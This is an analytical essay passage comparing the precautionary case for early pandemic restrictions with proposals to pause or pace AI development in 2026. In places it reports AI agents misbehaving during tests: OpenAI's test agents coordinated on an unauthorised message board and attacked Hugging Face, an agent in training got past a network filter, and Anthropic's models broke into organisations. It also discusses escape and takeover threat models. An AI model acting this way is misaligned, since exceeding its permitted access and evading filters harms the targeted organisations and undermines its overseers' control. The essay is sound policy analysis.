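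Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In January 2020 the world also depended on figures that Chinese officials chose to release, but within weeks other countries could count their own patients.

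If AI speeds up AI research, progress can be faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The doublings take 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months and so on, and however many there are, their total stays below

12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

No real process doubles forever. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop AI progress over the following 12 months. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, and it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

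### Why growth in capability is not growth in harm

If the fatality rate stays the same, twice as many infections cause twice as many deaths. Harm from AI does not rise in such simple proportion to its time horizon. By Bregman's figures, the horizon grew 1,440-fold between 2022 and early 2026, but deaths caused by AI did not grow nearly as much. A capable system would cause a catastrophe only if safeguards failed and either someone used it for that purpose or it pursued a harmful aim of its own.

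In its own conclusions, METR distinguishes between the two kinds of growth. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, but said that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone if it develops this fast, conceded in late October that a recent wave of hacking had done no major damage. In *AI #192*, he explains that security testers and other well-meaning hackers carried out most of the important attacks, and he expects that luck to run out.

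Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times essay, warns against drawing a rising line and calling it humanity's possible fate. That criticism is fair to anyone who treats METR's curve as a forecast of deaths. But a record of little harm so far is only weak reassurance, because harm can jump while capability rises steadily. Suppose an attack requires 20 steps to succeed. A system that completes each step half the time will succeed about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Defenders can shift the odds just as far the other way. If they have a 10% chance of blocking each step, the best system's success rate falls from 82% to 10%.

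Small AI disasters might be a better guide to larger ones than AI capability is. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of 10% of the world's population. Researchers can count the smaller losses as they happen and may learn something about the larger ones.

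How much they learn depends on how heavy the tail of the distribution is. With the α of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated from a list of epidemics, a disaster that kills at least 800 million people is about 4,600 times less likely than one that kills at least 1,000. With an α of 1, it is 800,000 times less likely. Nobody has a comparable list of AI disasters from which to estimate α.

### Systemic reach

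AI could be a systemic risk even without contagion, because many organisations depend on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different program, and each program fails on 1% of days. About ten hospitals have a failure on a typical day, and all 1,000 practically never fail together. If they all use the same program, they all fail on the same 1% of days. The average is still ten failures a day, but one fault can now stop the whole health service.

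Encryption is one such shared dependence. At the beginning of December 2026, the American government and eight technology companies urged a rapid change to new encryption methods after advances in codebreaking and computer security. In *AI #197*, Zvi thought the situation was still unclear. Whatever the cause, the appeal shows how many services would be exposed at once if a common method failed.

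Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the strongest version of the case for systemic reach. He warned that within a year a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet", according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Pavón's point about markets and purchasing decisions is the best reply for ordinary uses of AI, which industries adopt at different speeds. It does not answer Amodei's warning, because agents that break into computers can spread without anyone buying them.

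AI may also cause systemic trouble without any attack. When cyber incidents rose in mid-November, the usual explanation was that AI had overloaded a system or that a hurried security patch had crashed it. Zvi reports these assurances with some sarcasm in *AI #195*. Even if they were all true, AI was already straining systems that many people share. AI therefore meets the condition of systemic reach fairly well, although wide disruption is still far less severe than extinction.

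### Spread through connections

The clearest recent example of AI agents crossing a boundary came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, were communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

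The incident supports the note's general concern, because the agents used connections that their developer had not intended. In a later case, security testers got into Anthropic's internal messaging system through weaknesses in other companies' software. A developer can be exposed through its suppliers, much as a country that closes its border with one neighbour can still be infected through another.

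But the resemblance to an epidemic is limited. OpenAI had started all 1,200 agents itself, and only coordination spread among them. A virus reproduces in almost anyone it reaches, but an AI system that copied itself would need suitable computers, and their owners could switch them off. R0 has no accepted equivalent for such copies, so we cannot say whether a typical escape would grow or die out.

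Knowledge of how to build AI also spreads through connections, which is why McCandlish did not want to publish what had accelerated Anthropic's research. This spread has no parallel in the note, because developers have good commercial reasons to copy each other's methods, whereas travellers carried the coronavirus by accident. The note's fourth and fifth steps, on how infections escape screening and overwhelm contact tracers, therefore have very little bearing on AI.

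### Irreversibility

On this condition, the argument from ruin fits AI better than it fitted the coronavirus. Häggström explains that trial and error has generally served humanity well because when an inventor dies in a plane crash, others can learn from it and improve the design. But if people launch a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than they are, without making sure that it shares human values, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. That would be ruin in the narrow sense, which the 2020 virus probably could not have caused.

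Bate summarises a similar view held by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that competition ensures some developer will cut corners, and that a developer's good intentions no longer matter once its system escapes control.

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the same Stockholm institute as Häggström, rejects the premise. She argues that nobody can describe the operations by which machines would build machines smarter than people, because anyone who could would already have built them. She considers the prospect "purely speculative" and sees no rational basis for concern in it.

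Häggström replies that this argument would justify dismissing every technology that does not yet exist. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström argues that, by Hattiangadi's standard, the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons also had no rational basis. His reply succeeds against a blanket dismissal, but it does not show that superintelligence is likely, since people have also expected many inventions that they never got.

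Sceptics can point to many predicted catastrophes that did not happen. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution and resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming, and notes that civilisation still stands, but adds that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. The count alone is weak evidence, because by the formula used earlier for outbreaks, four predictions without a catastrophe rule out only a chance above 53% for each. Climate change and nuclear weapons also remain threats.

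The safe record of existing AI models is weak evidence too. If 20 frontier models, the most capable of their time, have caused no ruin, the same formula gives an upper limit of 14% on the risk of ruin per model. The formula assumes that each new model carries the same risk as the last, but developers build each one to be more capable, so past exposures were milder than future ones.

The ruin argument requires both a real danger and an irreversible outcome. In January 2020, the virus clearly existed and was spreading, but it was doubtful that a pandemic would lead to extinction. It is easier to believe that an uncontrollable superintelligence would lead to extinction, but nobody has observed such a system.

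### Unknown parameters

The January 2020 estimates of R0 ranged from 1.4 to about 5.5. Estimates of the danger from AI vary far more, and they refer to different events and deadlines. The table converts each AI estimate into a yearly risk, on the simplifying assumption that the risk is constant.

| Who | Event | Stated chance | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 superforecasters and other experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
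| The same group | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| Nine expert forecasters | AI kills most of humanity by 2200 | 30.5% | 0.2% |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | under 5% | under about 0.2% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher | AI kills everyone within ten years | over 10% | over 1% |

The first three rows use figures from The Irish Times, counted from 2023, and the other two use Harford's. Hubinger's figure for the yearly risk of extinction is at least 200 times that of the group that included superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called 10% "not unreasonable" but said nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

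Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, takes the spread as a sign that "we are clueless" and that the predictions tell us little about the world. Her distrust of the numbers is compatible with treating ignorance as a reason to act, as Norman and colleagues did with the coronavirus. Even the lowest estimate, 0.38%, is about one chance in 260 of human extinction this century, far above the tiny probabilities at which only the ruin argument would support a cheap precaution. Anyone who accepts that estimate can therefore justify taking the danger seriously without assuming infinite harm. A reader who considers all the estimates worthless would still need a reason to think the true figure is lower.

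People also disagree about whose estimates should count. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the assumption that people who build AI must know best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains about how journalists decide who is an expert and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". In 2020 an epidemiologist could draw on measurements from many earlier epidemics. AI researchers know more than outsiders about what their models can do but, like outsiders, have no past extinctions to study.

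The unknowns also differ in kind. In January 2020 researchers knew which numbers they were missing and how to obtain them, and contact tracing and blood tests supplied most of them within months. The most important unknown about advanced AI is whether people could keep control of a system more capable than they are. Tests on weaker systems can give hints but may not reveal how a stronger one will behave. AI clearly meets the condition of unknown parameters, but there is no reason to expect that they would become known within a few months.

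### Whether errors mostly make matters worse

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb thought that practically all the uncertainty about an epidemic made the problem potentially worse. Several recent errors in forecasting AI capabilities fit that pattern. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions made in mid-January, including one about METR's time horizon that already looked too conservative by early March. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

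Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also moved their dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's November findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast an even more advanced milestone for 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human team without AI. They calculate from METR's figures an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

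These are only a few forecasters over a period of fast progress, and the group emphasises that it revises its forecasts in both directions. METR's estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because its index covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. But the estimate may turn out too low if AI automates more of the research.

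Convexity applies to AI capability as it did to infections. Suppose the time horizon doubles every three months or every six, with equal probability. After two years it will have grown either 256-fold or 16-fold, an average of 136-fold. At a growth rate halfway between the two, it would have grown 64-fold. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore roughly doubles the expected horizon.

Uncertainty about how fast AI capability will grow raises expected harm, as uncertainty about a virus's spread does, only if harm grows with capability. Other unknowns could make the harm higher or lower. Safeguards might work better than developers fear, or a system's harmful aims might be harder to detect than they hope. Capability also brings benefits, such as faster medical research, so uncertainty about its growth raises expected gains as well as expected losses. Norman and colleagues could ignore gains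 because faster spread of a virus had no benefits, but anyone who applies their claim to AI has to show that losses grow faster than gains. Extinction would meet that requirement because it would end the benefits too, but the argument would then depend on how likely extinction is.

### Which parts of the diagnosis carry over

The argument about timing applies best to advanced AI. If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold while officials study the matter for a year. Krakovna's warning about institutions strengthens this argument, because a government that needs to see harm before it acts may not get a useful warning. Neither point requires an estimate of the chance of extinction.

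Advanced AI meets the condition of systemic reach, though harm would spread through shared software and networks instead of infection. It meets the conditions of unknown parameters and irreversibility even more strongly than the virus did, if people can build a superintelligence at all. But the specific claims about superspreaders, the lag between cases and deaths, and contact tracing do not apply to AI, and neither does the presumption that most errors make matters worse.

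Two further claims need separate support: that a sufficiently capable AI would cause a catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it pursued harmful aims, and that people could not stop it in time. The evidence for both has to come from tests of how AI systems behave and how well safeguards hold, not from a note about pandemics. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb did not have to explain how a virus could kill people, because 56 patients had already died.

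## Whether early restriction of AI would work as it did against the virus

In 2020, travel limits helped most while nearly all infections still came from abroad, and the delay they caused saved lives where a vaccine arrived before the virus did. The equivalent advice for AI is to slow or stop work on more capable models before anyone has measured how dangerous they are. Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown by December 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work by then.

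### Developers who keep going

The effect of a travel ban depends on what share of infected travellers it stops, while the effect of an AI pause depends mainly on how far behind the best developer outside it is. Suppose the leading developers stop and their nearest rival is four months behind. If the rival keeps its usual pace, it reaches their level after four months and then goes beyond it. The pause therefore delays frontier AI by four months, whether the leaders stop for half a year or for ten years.

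Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged behind the leading models by an average of four months. On its index of AI capability the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for some abilities, such as hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that testers sometimes run open models through services that make them perform worse.

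Many of the best open models are Chinese. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months apart from each other. On these figures, a pause would delay progress by a few months at most if one American company paused, and by less than a year if they all did.

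Followers may also slow down when the leaders stop, because they learn from the leaders' products. One method is distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. If a pause halved the followers' speed, they would need eight months to close a four-month gap. Amodei wants to widen the gap by restricting China's access to advanced chips, protecting models from theft and stopping unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

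These delays are small compared with what travel limits achieved. Closing Wuhan cut exported cases by about 80%, which is equivalent to undoing 2.3 doublings. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a pause would have to hold back every developer for about nine months to match that.

The incentives to act alone also differ. Mongolia protected its own people by closing its border, and did not need its neighbours to do the same. A developer that stops alone loses customers, and its staff are still exposed to other developers' models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, although all would be better off if they all stopped.

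Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. A travel ban carried no such risk, because delaying one virus did not put a worse one in its place. Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown or pause, loosely modelled on treaties about nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, it said the leading companies would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the call was genuine and thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed.

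A pause also cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and a newer Kimi model could do many of the same programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich. In late 2026, AI abilities at this level were therefore like the virus in a country where it was already spreading.

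### What would take the place of a vaccine

Vaccines gave border closures an end point, but restrictions on advanced AI have no agreed equivalent. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Developers would have to spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He also wanted more careful operations, more testing, and progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

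Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about alignment from current models.

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb reasoned that acting early against an epidemic costs little and works well because few people are infected yet. The case for acting early is almost reversed for AI, because an early pause may come before the systems researchers most need to study have been built.

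The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds this idea into a formal model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that safety research advances at a moderate pace until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he does not define precisely but which usually means AI that matches humans at most mental work. In the model, safety then improves very fast for some weeks or months, because researchers can examine the real system, and fairly fast for about another year. Progress slows once they have solved the easier problems. For many settings of the model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before releasing it.

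A developer that follows this plan has to recognise when to stop and be able to do so. Governments had the same problem in March 2020, and many acted one or two weeks late although they could see the epidemic growing. If AI is speeding up its own development, the last steps before it reaches a dangerous level will also be the quickest.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, asks only for preparation to slow AI development, not for a halt. It urges the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. Willison (2026)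 gives the number of signatories as 1,324. In a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI supported the effort and said it expected the world to need slower development "at some point in the future".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the extra time might let society "harden" around new capabilities. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* has a more detailed wish list that includes much better interpretability, practice for independent auditors, stronger ways of controlling AI systems and the automation of alignment research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity also puts much of their hope in automation. If AI can do alignment research, a short pause could achieve more, but people would be relying on systems that may not be aligned themselves.

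It would also be hard to know when the work was finished. A vaccine trial compares infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people and produces a number that outsiders can check. Bostrom's model shows how much weaker a safety test might be. He assumes that a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 10% of the time. If its risk stays the same, it has a 59% chance of passing five tests in a row. A system with a 20% risk has a 33% chance, and one with an 80% risk has almost none. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

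Hacking is an exception, because defenders can count the weaknesses they fix. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 in its own systems during its autumn delay. If open models reach a given level of hacking ability six to seven months after closed ones, defenders with closed models can use those months to find and fix weaknesses that attackers would later exploit. They have to get the fixes to users quickly, because a published fix can guide an attacker, as the Firefox case shows.

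### What a delay would cost

Unlike a virus, AI has benefits that a delay would postpone, and Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. At that rate, a six-week delay would correspond to about seven million deaths. That figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that AI would eventually prevent all such deaths and that a six-week delay now would postpone that point by the full six weeks. A pause by one company while its rivals continue would cost patients very little, but it would also add little safety.

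Bostrom directly rejects the comparison that Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb like best. In his view, developing superintelligence is not like Russian roulette but like a risky operation for someone who will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

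(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, but waiting may be better than both. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% today and safety research reduces it by a quarter each year, while 2.5% of people die each year of other causes. The table gives the chance that someone alive today lives to see a safe launch.

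| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Still alive at launch | Lives to see a safe launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 15% | 97.5% | 82.9% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 95.1% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 92.7% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 77.6% | 76.8% |

The best wait is three years, because research in the fourth year removes about two percentage points of risk, which is less than the share of people who die during that year. Waiting would not be worthwhile if research reduced the risk by only 5% a year, and one year would be enough if it reduced the risk by 90% a year. In Bostrom's fuller model, too, the best delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow but still useful. Valuing the near future more than the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, and expecting a much better life after AGI shortens it.

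Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive, and a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* stresses that this leaves out other important factors. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction per year, and the risk from AI starts at the same 20% and falls by a quarter each year, the best wait rises from three years to 14. In 2003, Bostrom showed that even very long delays can be right from this point of view.

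The note had already distinguished the two standpoints, arguing that individuals may take repeated risks but humanity may not. A dying patient may sensibly choose a dangerous operation, but the patient's death does not end the species. Bostrom's argument is persuasive to someone who thinks the interests of living people should decide the matter, but it does not refute the argument from ruin, which concerns humanity's survival. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He is 58 and would gain from medical progress, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

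A delay would also change the risk of pandemics. Bostrom expects a well-aligned superintelligence to help counter new bioweapons, and a pause would postpone that help. Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, is more worried about the AI that people already have. He thinks it can help someone at a laboratory bench much as a tutor helps someone repair a washing machine, which is far more useful than a manual. He cites five cases from an Anthropic report in which researchers used Anthropic's models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Nobody knows whether they meant to build weapons, but some bypassed access controls and hid sensitive parts of their work.

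Both claims can be true, since current AI may help attackers more than defenders while a later system helps defenders more. A pause between the two would then prolong the dangerous stage, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause can do harm. Tabarrok doubts that faster science would protect people soon, because institutions still have to turn discoveries into vaccines and distribute them. He recommends monitoring wastewater, developing vaccine libraries in advance and planning trials before an outbreak. These measures are fairly cheap and make sense whether or not AI development slows.

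Several other items on Bostrom's list have parallels in the pandemic. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance suddenly when it ends, much as the virus spread rapidly through China once the government dropped its controls. A temporary pause can also become a permanent ban. Bostrom fears that enforcement could require a controlling state apparatus, which would be much harder to undo than an airport closure.

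### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training after incidents. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face attack in July had forced the company to pause its training. In August the company announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. According to OpenAI, an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

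Anthropic also acted after security incidents of its own. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and in August it reported pausing some riskier training for several weeks.

Amodei said that no incident had caused Anthropic's autumn delay, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 others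 were following.

The pauses after incidents can be consistent with the note, because Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb were also responding to an event, the outbreak in Wuhan. They wanted governments to act before researchers had measured the virus, even in places with few or no cases. In his September essay, Amodei comes close to this by asking every leading AI company to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. Anthropic's November delay fits the note better than anything OpenAI did, though it still came after several warnings.

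Google did not join the six-week pause and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. At the recent pace of AI progress, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, and the pause slowed only one company. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time.

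The note gave no terms for ending its restrictions. Anthropic's delay is better in this respect, because the company set a review date and said it would wait longer if its progress on safety and security was not good enough by January. But the company judges that progress itself, under pressure from investors who first bought its shares on 19 November. New Zealand's Covid commissioners wanted governments to give up control over this kind of review.

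Voluntary commitments can also change. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A pause by a company without a lead does gain the world very little time. But if every developer applied the same condition, none would stop when the race was closest, which is also when they are most likely to cut corners on safety.

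### A waiting period for new models

Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. He proposes a speed limit instead. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

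In the earlier example of accelerating progress, where each doubling of capability takes 20% less time than the last, the twentieth doubling takes only five days. If developers have to wait 14 days at each doubling, the twentieth takes 19 days, and with a 90-day wait it takes 95. All 20 doublings together take 4.9 years without a wait, 5.7 years with a 14-day wait and 9.9 years with a 90-day wait. The rule hardly matters while progress is slow, but it keeps the doublings from becoming arbitrarily fast. Its effect would be smaller in practice, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

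Holding back an AI model that may be dangerous resembles quarantine, because both allow time for a hidden problem to appear. Australia and New Zealand held arrivals for 14 days because most infected people would fall ill or test positive within that time. Nobody has measured how long a hidden flaw in an AI model takes to show, so there is no such evidence for a wait of 14 days or 90.

The waiting period is one of five elements he wants in American law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the other four:

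- Companies would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test and audit models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to that of employees.
- Authorities could block the training or release of models that fall short of safety standards for their level of capability.

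Outside inspection would help with the problem Anthropic had raised in June, because rivals are more likely to slow down if they can check that others have done so.

### Opposition to slowing down

The American government has not agreed to limit the speed of AI development. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI and had said a few days earlier that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Companies may struggle to arrange a slowdown without the government. Amodei says some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult, and competition law generally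 restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.

Some critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but argues that the industry should not regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears the regulator instead. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write rules that keep smaller ones out.

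These objections apply more strongly to AI than they did to border closures, which gave airlines no advantage over their competitors. A leading AI company can benefit from a slowdown that keeps its competitors behind. But self-interest does not explain why Anthropic delayed its own model while Google continued, and suspicion of self-interest is a better argument for independent control of the limits than for having no limits.

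Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call in September, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back what they develop. Holding back releases protects the public from misuse and gives competitors less to copy, but it does little about the danger that appeared in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked other companies during an internal test. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Amodei's second essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Such limits would require a reliable way to measure intelligence beyond the human level.

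Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think all of this is too weak. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A permanent ban needs no rule for reopening, but an American law would not bind Chinese developers, who by Amodei's estimate are at most about a year behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid that weakness by proposing a worldwide ban that also covers the necessary computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Bostrom remarks that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They would then have to decide, like a government with closed borders, what evidence would be good enough to end the restriction.
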